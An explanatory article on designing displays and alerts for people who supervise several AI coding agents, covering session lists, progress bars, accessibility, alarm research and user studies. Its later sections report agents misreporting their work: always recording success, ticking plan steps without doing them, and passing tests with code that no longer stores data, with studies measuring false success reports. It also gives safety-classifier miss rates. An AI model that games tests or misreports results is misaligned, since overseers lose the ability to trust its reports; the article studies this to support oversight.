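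Subagents that hit an error, such as a usage limit, could also return the error message to the main agent as a successful result. The main agent might then build on that result, and a user who saw only the main session would have no sign that part of the work was missing.

Status indicators could also suggest trouble when there was none. Progress indicators for background jobs could freeze for minutes during a long command, which made a healthy job look stalled. Remote sessions could flicker between "Working" and "Idle" when a background agent finished.

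A display can limit the damage from bugs like these by showing how old its information is. Since October 2026, Claude Code has shown "Catching up…" when a user returns to a cloud session whose messages are not yet up to date. A list of sessions could show the age of the information in every row. For example, "Working, last tool result 14 minutes ago" gives the user a reason to check the session even if the "working" status is wrong.

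## Showing many agents on one screen

A screen for several agents has to show the user which session to open next and enough about that session to act on, but space for both is limited. One-line rows can cover dozens of sessions but show little about each, while a terminal window shows everything one agent prints but may fill a quarter of the screen.

### Four layouts

Claude Code's agent view is a compact list of one-line rows grouped by state, with "Ready for review" and "Needs input" above "Working" and "Completed". *Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for Claude Code and Codex that fits three dozen projects on a laptop screen.

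Other products group sessions by project or date. By default, the Agents window in VS Code groups them by workspace, and the editor's ordinary chat panel groups them by time. On the forum for Cursor, another code editor, Richard_Pickett complained that switching between two or three active threads meant collapsing groups and scrolling through old ones. A feature request titled *Improve Agent conversation sorting and grouping* describes the same problem, with one running conversation at the top of the list and another at the bottom. Cursor can group conversations by status, as a reply to Richard_Pickett pointed out, but the user has to find the option in a menu.

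An advantage of grouping by project is that rows mostly stay in place. In a list grouped by state, a row moves whenever its agent starts, stops or asks a question, so users can't learn where to find it. Grouping by project is therefore better for returning to a particular piece of work, though grouping by state is better for deciding where to go next. Agent view and Zellij (2026), a program that manages terminal sessions, both let the user switch between the two groupings with one shortcut.

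Agent view puts failed sessions in its "Completed" group. When that group doesn't fit on the screen, the extra rows fold into a line such as "… 5 more", so a failure can be hidden while less urgent successes stay visible. GitLab's planned list groups failed sessions with the ones that need the user, which is safer.

Columns for each stage of work are useful when some tasks have to wait for others. The ParallelPilot dashboard from Long and colleagues has columns for "Done", "Running Now" and "Next", with a row for each agent. In their example, two tasks edit the same file, so one agent does them in turn, and the second task stays under "Next" until the developer has confirmed the first. A list of sessions has no obvious place for a task that hasn't started. But the columns don't show which agents need attention urgently. An agent waiting for an answer stays under "Running Now" beside agents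 that don't need help, so its card has to turn yellow and blink.

A grid of live terminals doesn't depend on status detection. If the software wrongly labels a session as working, the user can still read the agent's unanswered question. But the user has to work out each agent's status from text that shrinks with every added pane. Users can also easily type into the wrong pane. VS Code can tile sessions, but only one pane is active at a time (Microsoft's *Configure the Agents window* explains the controls). VS Code's guide tells users to confirm which pane is active before they send feedback or run a command.

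Unlike a sorted list, an inbox lets the user clear sessions from it. In Zellij's inbox, a user can answer an agent from a preview, dismiss its entry or mute it. GitLab argues for an inbox because search and filters help people find sessions they already know about, but don't help them notice others.

A display that shows only the sessions needing attention can miss some, depending on its rules for what to include. VS Code can show a number on its application icon that counts sessions that are waiting for input, have stopped with unread results, or have stopped with failing checks on an open pull request. A session still in progress counts only if it is waiting for input, so an agent that has been repeating the same failing test for an hour would not add to the number. Dismissing a session from VS Code's inbox also moves it to "Done" without stopping it, although new activity can bring it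 back.

People with more than one monitor can combine these layouts. In the ParallelPilot trial, some participants kept the dashboard on one monitor and the live terminal sessions on another. They used the dashboard to decide which session to look at, then checked the terminal to see what the agent had done.

### Sort order and row contents

Within a group, the best order depends on the effect of each delay. An agent that has waited twelve minutes for an answer may be less urgent than one that has waited two minutes and is holding up two other tasks. ParallelPilot stars a task whose completion frees an agent for the next one. A display without information about how tasks depend on each other can at least put the longest wait first. Agent view lets users pin and reorder rows by hand.

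A row should contain enough for the user to decide whether to open the session:

- **Task name.** Claude Code generates a name from the prompt, and the user can change it. Zellij recommends naming each agent's pane, because the label then appears in its notifications too.
- **State.** A group heading can supply this. When agent view groups by directory instead, it adds the state to the row as a word.
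- **Last activity or pending question.** A working row in agent view describes what the agent is doing, and a blocked one shows what it is asking. The actual question is much more useful than "needs input", since the user may be able to answer it on the spot.
- **Elapsed time**, with a word that says what it measures.

The time at the end of a row in agent view is confusing because it counts from when the session was created. Suppose one session started three hours ago and asked a question a minute ago, while another started 20 minutes ago and has been waiting for 15. The first row shows 3 hours and the second shows 20 minutes, so the first session looks more urgent even though the second has been waiting longer. Agent view gives the waiting time only in a preview panel. GitLab plans to show how long a session has been in its current state, which would be 1 minute and 15 minutes in this example.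 For a session that is still working, the time since the last sign of progress is more useful than its total age or the time in its current state.

GitLab also wants each row to show what started the session, what it produced and what has changed since the user last looked, which is a lot for one line. Ye and colleagues save space by showing a project's blocker, its next step and the date of its latest evidence only when the user hovers over it. The top of their screen shows how much of each account's usage quota remains, which could warn a user before several sessions hit the same limit.

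### From a row to the work

A good row saves the user time in the session, but they still have to open it when a decision depends on the code. In agent view, pressing the space bar opens a preview panel that shows the full question or result and accepts a reply. Pressing Enter opens the whole conversation, with a short recap of what happened while the user was away.

If an agent is waiting for permission, a reply typed in the preview panel doesn't grant it. The reply joins a queue and the agent keeps waiting, so a user who types "yes" and moves on may come back to find that nothing has happened. When users can't respond to a request from a panel, it should take them directly to where they can.

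ParallelPilot has more levels. The user can go from the one-line summary to a longer record of the session's decisions and progress, then to the raw log, and each card links directly to the agent's terminal. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office, and the user can open different levels of detail at different desks. Eight participants answered questions about agents' traces in an average of 90 seconds each with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with an existing viewer. However, participants knew from the questions where to look, so the result applies to finding a known kind of fact, which is easier than noticing that something is wrong.

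### Showing progress

A "working" status doesn't show whether an agent has just begun or is nearly done, so displays add elapsed time, a plan with completed steps ticked off, or a percentage.

Elapsed time is the easiest indicator to justify because it requires no prediction. It is useful when the user knows roughly how long a job takes, but with an unfamiliar task, the user may not be able to judge whether forty minutes is too long.

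A plan with ticked steps gives more information. GitHub (2025) introduced task lists that Copilot's agents keep in the chat, at first as an experiment. A user can see when the agent has skipped a step or is about to start on something unwanted, and can intervene in time. But the agent ticks the steps itself, and it may tick "add tests" after writing one test that can't fail.

A progress percentage needs a total. For a file copy, this is the number of bytes, which is known before copying starts. An agent's total comes from its plan, which can change. Suppose an agent has finished six of eight steps, then discovers that the database needs changing too and adds four more. Its progress falls from 75% to 50%, although it has lost no work and now understands the job better. If the display never lets the figure fall, it stays at 75% until the agent finishes three more steps. Steps also differ in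 size, so the last two of eight could take longer than the first six. An agent that writes its own plan can also reach 100% without finishing the job, by leaving the hard part out of the plan.

Ye and colleagues' dashboard is a serious attempt to deal with this. A separate agent writes a checklist for each project and gives every item a weight, so the agents that do the work only report against it. The bar is then a weighted sum:

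$$\text{progress} = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Here $w_i$ is an item's share of the project and $f_i$ is the fraction of the item that is finished. In the demonstration, a set of 30 test runs makes up 30% of a project. When an agent reports 23 finished runs instead of 17, the bar rises by 30% × 6/30, or six points, from 58.4% to 64.4%.

Each report is a "receipt" that lists the result and the files that support it. The software accepts a receipt only if its items are on the current checklist, its files are inside the project, and those files match their recorded fingerprints. Work without a receipt can still count toward the total if an agent estimated it earlier, and the bar shows that estimate in a lighter shade. In the example, 47 points of the 58.4% had receipts and 11.4 were estimated. The bar reaches 100% only after every item has passed and the project has been accepted.

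These checks make the number traceable but don't guarantee that it's correct. A matching fingerprint shows that a file hasn't changed since the agent reported it, but not that the file supports the claim. The weights are also an agent's judgement, though users can inspect them. The percentage depends heavily on what the total includes. A bar that counted only component checks would have been full for one of the lab's own hardware projects, which had passed all 30. The project stood at 25% because integration, configuration and quality testing remained.

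About 30 members of the lab use the dashboard, but Ye and colleagues haven't yet compared it with an ordinary project table in a controlled study.

In *The Importance of Percent-Done Progress Indicators for Computer-Human Interfaces* (1985), Myers found that people strongly preferred to have a progress bar during long tasks. In *Rethinking the Progress Bar* (2007), Harrison, Amento and colleagues found that pauses near the end made a wait seem longer, while bars that sped up towards the end made it seem shorter. An agent's bar is likely to pause near the end, since problems often turn up in the final tests. These experiments measured how people felt about waiting, and a bar that makes a wait feel shorter doesn't necessarily help anyone supervise an agent.

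For most agent sessions, showing progress as a count is easier to justify than showing a percentage, because the number of steps can change. For example, "6 of 12 steps, 4 added at 14:10" shows that the plan grew and when. A percentage makes sense when the total is fixed, such as when 23 of 30 test runs are complete.

### Colour, blinking and screen readers

Status displays rely heavily on colour, and roughly one man in twelve has some form of colour blindness. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, contain three rules relevant to these displays.

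The first, "Use of Color" (criterion 1.4.1), prohibits using colour as the only visual means of conveying information. A red dot and a green dot of the same shape break this rule if nothing else distinguishes a failure from a success. The table shows how four sessions could appear with colour alone and in a form that would remain readable when printed in black and white.

| Colour only | Works without colour |
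|---|---|
| Yellow dot, "Server bug" | **?** Needs input: Server bug. "Should refunds reduce the total?" Waiting 6 min |
| Blue dot, "Tests" | **▶** Working: Tests. Last result 20 sec ago |
| Green dot, "Website feature" | **✓** Completed: Website feature. Not yet reviewed |
| Red dot, "Deployment" | **✕** Failed: Deployment. Server refused the password |

The right-hand version can still use colour, which helps many people scan the list faster. The word and symbol give everyone else the same information.

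Agent view partly follows this pattern, since its headings or rows name the state. But Claude Code's guide tells users to merge a pull request when its number turns green, and a user who can't see the green has to check the pull request itself. WCAG covers web content and may not formally apply to a terminal program, but users who can't distinguish the colors have the same problem there.

"Status Messages" (criterion 4.1.3) covers people who use a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud. If a web page adds a message about a result, an error, a wait or the progress of a task, the page's code has to identify it as a status message. The screen reader can then announce it without moving the user away from what they were doing. In the example, the page could put "Server bug needs input" in an element with the role "status". The clock in each row should be outside that element, or the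 screen reader may interrupt the user every minute.

When a user is working in one Claude Code session, the bottom of the screen can show how many background agents are waiting. Screen-reader mode hides this count, so the users who most need it announced have to find it elsewhere.

Finally, under "Pause, Stop, Hide" (criterion 2.2.2), users must be able to pause, stop or hide anything that starts blinking by itself, blinks for more than five seconds and appears beside other content, unless the blinking is essential. A card that blinks until somebody answers the agent would need such a control. To avoid this, the card could blink for less than five seconds and then keep a thick border and the words "Needs input".

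### The ParallelPilot experiment

Long and colleagues tested their dashboard, ParallelPilot, with 16 developers in August 2026. Each developer worked on two small software projects, a dating app and a shopping app, using ParallelPilot for only one of them. Each project had six tickets (written requests for a change). Two of the tickets required edits to the same file, and another two depended on each other. Developers had 20 minutes per project and used a laptop with two extra monitors.

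In both conditions, participants used GitHub Copilot as the coding agent and could open as many sessions as they liked. Half began with ParallelPilot and half without it, and the researchers varied which project went with which condition. This keeps practice or an easier project from favouring the dashboard.

| Measure (average unless stated) | Without | With | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
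| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Developers who completed all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 | Not tested |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 | Borderline |
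| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

The last six rows are the developers' own ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The final column adjusts for the number of comparisons, since making many comparisons will turn up some differences by chance.

Developers completed more tickets in less time with the ParallelPilot dashboard, and 14 of the 16 preferred it to their usual setup. But their awareness of overall progress rose by 2.63 points, while their awareness of what each agent was doing rose by only 1.06. One participant said that with the dashboard, "I will focus less on what each agent is doing". Two others said that without it, they had to work out again what the agent had done each time they switched sessions, and that this helped them remember.

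Control may not have improved because knowing that an agent has stopped doesn't tell a developer how to correct it, and an agent taking the wrong approach can look busy throughout. Nine developers said ParallelPilot made no difference to how easily they could verify the output, four found verification easier with it, and three found it easier without it. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in control, but any such improvement would have to be much smaller than the improvement in noticing.

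The noticing score is less reliable than the ticket counts because developers rated their own noticing after each project. They also knew which tool the researchers had built, which may have made their ratings more favorable.

The ticket counts don't measure quality either. The researchers checked that each reported ticket matched a real change in the code, but the developers didn't have to review the code, so a developer who quickly accepted faulty work could have scored better than one who stopped to examine the code.

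The study may understate the dashboard's benefit. Twenty minutes gives people little time to forget what they asked an agent to do, so a tool that restores context might help more over a full day. Also, 14 developers ran out of tickets while using ParallelPilot, so we don't know how many more they could have done. But the study may overstate the benefit for other developers, since all the participants came from one company and most were new to parallel sessions. More practised developers may already have a setup that works.

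The biggest difficulty is that ParallelPilot did much more than display status. Before any agent started, it analysed the tickets, warned about shared files and proposed which agent should do what. The developers who reported the largest gains in planning and coordination also tended to gain most in tickets completed, while gains in monitoring correlated with feeling more efficient. These correlations come from 16 people and can't establish cause, but the planning tool may have produced much of the extra output, and the dashboard may mainly have made the work feel easier.

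## Deciding when to interrupt the user

A status indicator is useful only while someone is looking at it. An alert, such as a sound, a desktop notification or a message to a phone, can reach a user who is doing something else, but it also interrupts them.

Some signals reach only users who can see the screen. A ParallelPilot card, for example, blinks when an agent has a question. Long and colleagues explain their dashboard with a fictional developer who is getting up for a break when a card starts to blink. She answers the question and then leaves. If the agent had asked ten seconds later, it would have waited until she came back. One developer they interviewed described such delays as "wasting my agent's time".

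### Weighing delay against interruption

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) proposes alerting users to a new email when finding out late would harm them more than the interruption would. The harm from finding out late depends partly on how soon they would have checked their email anyway.

For a single agent event, a simplified version of the rule is to send an alert if:

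$$p \times c \times w > k$$

Here p is the probability that the event is real, c is the harm done by each minute of delay, w is the number of minutes before the user would look without an alert, and k is the harm done by the interruption.

Suppose an interruption takes two minutes of the user's time, including the time to get back into their work, and the user loses 0.2 minutes for each minute an agent is blocked. A permission request is certainly real, so p is 1. If the user wouldn't otherwise look for 30 minutes, an alert saves six minutes and is worth sending. If they would look within five minutes, it saves at most one minute, which is less than the interruption takes. The alert breaks even when the user would otherwise look after ten minutes.

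The less certain an event is, the longer the expected delay must be to justify an alert. If only 32% of a detector's warnings are real, an alert saves an average of 1.9 minutes, slightly less than the user loses to the interruption, even when the user would otherwise be away for 30 minutes.

Horvitz and colleagues also showed why grouping messages helps. A notification about three finished sessions takes longer to read than a notification about one, but it interrupts the user only once. Suppose hearing about each session is worth one minute of the user's time. If a notification about one session takes up two minutes and a combined notification about all three takes up 2.5, only the combined notification is worth sending.

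Nobody knows precisely how much an interruption will disrupt the user. Horvitz and colleagues proposed estimating this from the user's calendar, typing and office sounds. Agent software could start with something simpler, such as holding less urgent alerts while the user is typing or in a meeting.

### Ranking the events

Rough costs are enough to rank events. For each one, a designer can ask these questions in order:

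1. Could the agent be doing damage, for example by repeating a payment? If so, alert the user immediately, whatever the session's status.
2. Has work stopped until the user acts? If so, send a notification, starting with the sessions that the user can restart most quickly.
3. Is the software unsure that there is a problem? If so, start with a quiet signal and make it stronger if the evidence grows.
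4. Is another agent or person waiting for the result? If so, move the event up.
5. Can the remaining events wait? If so, combine them into one notification.

The result for a typical session would be:

| Event | Default signal | When to make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked on permission or a question | Notification at once | Other tasks depend on the answer |
| Failed | Notification, combined with related failures | The agent left something half changed, such as a live website |
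| Stalled | Change in the session's row, then a notification | The silence continues well beyond the normal range |
| Completed | Count on an icon, or a combined notification | Somebody is waiting for the result |
| Progressing | None | Never |

Blocked and failed agents have both stopped, but an alert about a blocked agent usually comes first because a ten-second answer may restart an hour of work. A failure may take twenty minutes to diagnose, so finding it a few minutes earlier makes less difference. A stall alert ranks lower because it may be a false alarm, as the earlier timeout calculation showed.

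### How many alerts are real

Failures are rare in most people's work, which makes even a good detector produce many false alarms. Suppose a user starts 40 runs a day and 5% of them fail. The detector flags 90% of the failures and 10% of the sound runs. Two runs fail, so there are 1.8 true alerts a day on average. The other 38 runs produce 3.8 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.90}{2 \times 0.90 + 38 \times 0.10} = \frac{1.8}{5.6} \approx 32\%$$

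About two alerts in three are false because there are 19 successful runs for every failure. If the detector flagged only 2% of successful runs, it would raise 0.76 false alerts a day, and about 70% of alerts would be real.

But that figure assumes the detector still catches 90% of failures. Simply raising its threshold also makes it miss more of them. The table shows the effect over a five-day week with 200 runs and ten failures, assuming that the detector scores each run and that the scores of sound and failed runs form two bell curves of equal width.

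| Sound runs flagged | False alerts a week | Failures caught | Failures missed | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 10% | 19 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 32% |
| 5% | 9.5 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 46% |
| 2% | 3.8 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 65% |
| 1% | 1.9 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 76% |

Raising the threshold until the detector flags 2% of successful runs instead of 10% removes about 15 false alerts a week, but the detector then misses two more failures. If each false alert takes two minutes to check, the change saves half an hour, so it is worthwhile only if each missed failure wastes less than about 15 minutes. For 70% of alerts to be real failures without the detector missing more of them, it needs better evidence, such as an exit code as well as a model's reading of the log.

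In Claude Code's auto mode, software decides whether to block an agent's action so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. In Anthropic's tests, as reported by gu-log (2026), the first stage of checking wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while the full process wrongly flagged 0.4%. But the full process missed 17% of overeager actions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. That test had only 52 examples, but misses also rose from 1.8% to 5.7% in a test with 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

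The low false-alarm rate matters because the software checks so many actions. In a job with 60 tool calls, the first stage alone would wrongly flag about five. The full process would wrongly flag about one call in every four such jobs.

### What false alarms and misses do to people

The calculations so far treat each false alarm as a fixed loss of a few minutes. In experiments, false alarms also changed how people responded to later alerts.

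Meyer, in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), gave students a visual detection task modelled on running a production plant, with a warning indicator to help them. The students partly adjusted to how reliable the indicator was, but they kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment. The results suggested two kinds of trust, which Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) developed further:

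- Compliance means acting when a warning appears. For someone running agents, this is opening a session when an alert arrives.
- Reliance means taking no precautions while there is no warning, such as getting on with other work while the agents are quiet.

In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The student had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Each trial lasted 30 seconds.

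One group of students had no help, and the other three groups had a spoken alarm. The alarm was always right for the first of these three, gave many false alarms for the second, and missed most failures for the third. The researchers told students which kind of mistake to expect.

| | No alarm | Always right | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures announced, out of 40 | None | 40 | 40 | 8 |
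| False alarms, out of 40 normal trials | None | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Average response time to a failure | 0.82 sec | 0.42 sec | 1.91 sec | 0.88 sec |
| Sensitivity (higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Students with many false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no alarm. They wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms, and they took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds when the alarm was always right. Students whose alarm missed failures still responded quickly when it sounded, and they watched the gauge and caught 95% of the failures it missed.

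False alarms also reduced reliance. Before anything had happened in a trial, the false-alarm group did worse at the joystick task, with an average error of 243. The group with misses averaged 182, which wasn't significantly different from the false-alarm group, and the other two groups averaged 98 and 131. Students who had heard many false alarms apparently kept checking the gauge while the alarm was silent, although it never missed a failure.

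In that group, 56% of alarms were real, which is better than the 32% in the example with 40 runs. The comparison isn't exact, since failures were far more common in the experiment and a student could check the gauge at a glance. Each false alarm about an agent takes more of the user's time, because they have to open a session and read what the agent did.

One objection is that Dixon and colleagues used extreme alarms that made only one kind of mistake. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), addressed this with 60 students who looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red or green cue gave advice, and both colours were sometimes wrong. Students relied on the green cues when 95% of red cues were right but showed no reliance on them when only 75% of red cues were right, even though the green cues were right 90% of the time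 in both cases. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no significant effect on how students responded to the red ones.

It isn't clear why false alarms do this wider damage. One explanation is that people notice a false alarm more easily than a miss, but Wiczorek and colleagues showed a cue in every aided trial and told students each time whether they had been right, which should have made misses easy to notice too. Another is that people are more afraid of missing something, so any sign that a system is unreliable makes them check for themselves. Designers still can't assume that misses are harmless, because Wiczorek and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which a few misses greatly reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger rise in false alarms.

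Permission requests can similarly wear down users' attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, also from Anthropic, reports that users approve 97% of requests. That rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests, because careful users would also approve 97% if that many were harmless.

Stronger evidence comes from a test with 1,053 paid participants, in which Anthropic replaced a routine permission request with a dangerous command partway through a coding session. Participants caught the command 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. Putting permission requests at the top of the ranking therefore works only if agents make few of them.

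Even a specific warning may not be enough. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code despite an explicit warning and said they "didn't dwell on" it.

### Alarm limits in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with too many alarms for decades, and their standards limit how many one operator should receive. The main ones are the American ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines their targets. EEMUA has since published a fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

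| Measure for one operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

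The target of one alarm every ten minutes gives the operator time to assess a problem, correct it and see whether the correction worked. Two experiments at Louisiana State University, described in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, suggest that people can handle more for a while. Students working on a simulated pipeline responded as quickly to ten alarms in ten minutes as to one, but slowed at 20. Professional operators then worked for an hour at 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. They took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where alarms began to queue.

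The queue formed because 30 alarms at 26 seconds each take 13 minutes to handle, and they arrived within ten. But the operators had no other work to do, and an agent's question can easily take two minutes to answer, so five questions would fill the ten minutes. The plant targets are therefore a better guide to what an agent user can handle than the experimental maximum, although they weren't designed for this work.

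Some of the plants' methods also transfer well:

- An alarm has to indicate a problem that requires the operator to act. By this rule, "agent started the tests" shouldn't be an alert.
- Engineers add a short delay to alarms that switch on and off repeatedly. The same delay would stop notifications from a session that flickers between "Working" and "Idle".
- An operator can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which silences it temporarily. Zellij lets users mute an agent, and a mute that expires after an hour is safer than one the user has to remember to remove.

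Floods of notifications are likely with agents too, because several sessions can lose their connection or reach a usage limit at the same time. One notification that reads "Usage limit reached, 6 sessions paused" is more useful than six separate ones.

### The warnings at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, received 97 emails about a fault before it cost the company more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial regulator.

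In 2012, Knight Capital was putting new code on eight servers that sent orders to the stock market. A technician missed one server, which still had an old function called Power Peg. At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began to send emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

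When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades. On a monitoring screen, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up, but the screen didn't show the limits or send automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

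The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had made the emails part of its monitoring. A second person checking the installation could also have caught the mistake. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

More than one email arrived each minute, which would have made them easy to dismiss as noise, and the words "Power Peg disabled" don't explain what was about to go wrong. The emails also went to a group, and no procedure made anyone responsible for acting on them. A team that sends its agents' failure alerts to a shared channel could repeat the mistake. Each alert should go to a named person and clearly state the consequence of the failure and the action needed. If that person doesn't respond, a repeated alert should go to someone else.

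### The Sidecar study

Plant operators are on duty to respond to alarms, but people who use agents usually have other things to do. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what users do while an agent works for a few minutes. They first interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company, and asked each to describe two or three recent waits.

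The participants couldn't predict how long an agent would take. One said it could finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often watched the agent in case it made a mistake, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But they found most of the agent's output hard to follow, and watching felt like wasted time. One participant regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

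Leaving wasn't much better. Eleven people switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media, which often held their attention longer than they intended. If they opened a new chat to plan the next step, it had no information about the work in progress.

Participants wanted help they could ignore. One expected to react to prominent suggestions with "don't tell me what to do". The researchers had tried cards that appeared during a wait and then disappeared, but found them too distracting.

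They instead built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the main agent that can read the agent's work but can't change it. Below the chat, the panel lists decisions the agent has made without being asked and ideas the user might explore. The user can discuss these in Sidecar and prepare the next instruction while the main agent continues.

Sixteen other people then tested the Sidecar panel. Eight made short videos and eight built small web tools. Each person did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one with the ordinary interface, in varying order. The typical wait was just over a minute in both conditions. Participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. They left the agent's tab in 7 of 63 waits with Sidecar and 26 of 56 without it.

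| Median rating, from 1 to 7 | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention drifted from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Felt involved in the agent's work | 3.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Considered new alternatives | 4.0 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Time pressure | 2.5 | 5.0 | No |
| Effort | 3.0 | 4.5 | No |
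| Understood what the agent was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | No |
| Noticed choices they hadn't asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 | No |

The last column adjusts for the number of comparisons. Sidecar kept people on the task, but it also increased mental demand, and this effect was as clear as any of the benefits. Some of the extra thinking was about the task itself, which participants welcomed. The rest went into interpreting suggestions and relating them to the agent's work, especially when a suggestion concerned something several steps ahead or arrived while the participant was still considering the previous one.

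Six participants said Sidecar helped them find unwanted decisions during a run, but the ratings for noticing such decisions didn't improve significantly. Many also paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code. The tasks were short and the interface was new, so the mental demand might fall with practice. Interest could fade too, since five participants said they were engaged partly because Sidecar was new.

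The participants' dislike of pop-ups is a good reason not to interrupt them with suggestions. It is weaker evidence against alerts for blocked agents, because the interviews discussed pop-ups as a way to help people use the wait productively, and the experiment didn't compare Sidecar with notifications. Six participants complained that while doing something else, they had to keep returning in case the agent had stalled or needed them. "You're constantly checking", one said. A reliable alert would remove much of the need to check.

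The length of the wait also affects the choice. When an agent finishes in just over a minute, the user may be back soon anyway, so a completion alert saves little time. A blocked agent stays blocked until someone answers, and forketyfork's agents sometimes waited for hours. Under the earlier assumptions, the user loses 24 minutes to a two-hour wait and two minutes to an interruption, so even a user who dislikes pop-ups would benefit from one in that case.

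A separate panel of suggestions for each agent would multiply the mental demand on the user. Pu and colleagues propose a single panel that prioritizes the runs that most need attention. Sidecar already holds back new suggestions while the user is typing to the main agent. An alert about a blocked agent could also wait until the user pauses, but only for a minute or two, because a user absorbed in another task may not pause for an hour.

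## Finding out whether "completed" means correct

A user who returns to a finished session after an alert still has to decide whether to accept the work. A green status helps little, because it usually means only that the run ended normally, the agent reported success, or the work passed a limited test.

Some agents report success whatever happens. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyses runs from AppWorld, a set of test tasks in shopping, payment and other personal apps. The agents record their own status in a database, and two of the four agent designs always recorded "success" when they finished, even if they had failed the task. Other agents sometimes report failure, but they are still judging their own work. *AI Agents Lie About Being Done* (Hinshelwood, 2026) describes an agent that reported every task complete when half the tests were missing.

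A test doesn't depend on the agent's opinion, but it covers only what somebody thought to include. In Lorica (2026), *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, the computer scientist Ion Stoica gives the example of an agent that made a simple database about six times faster. The database no longer stored any data, but it passed its tests because the test values followed a pattern and the agent's code calculated each expected answer on demand. Leth (2026), in *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't*, reports a less extreme case, in which a new safety check made one operation in a food-journal app 22 times slower. Nearly all the tests checked only whether results were correct, but one happened to have a time limit, which revealed the slowdown.

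### How often agents report success on failed work

Several studies from 2026 measured false reports of success in different kinds of work. Advani used simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, as well as AppWorld. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots, and *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on tasks that researchers had made harder. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined what agents told developers in real coding sessions.

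| Kind of work | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customer service | Failed runs that ended with a report of success | 36% |
| Personal apps (AppWorld) | Failed runs with a recorded status, where the status was "success" | 76% |
| Robot tasks | Failed attempts that the agent reported as successful | 15%, 34% and 27% for three systems |
| Web tasks made harder | Runs that the agent ended as complete but had failed | 54% to 85% for six text-based agents |
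| File reviews | Incomplete reviews that didn't disclose the gap | 80% |
| Real coding sessions | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37% |

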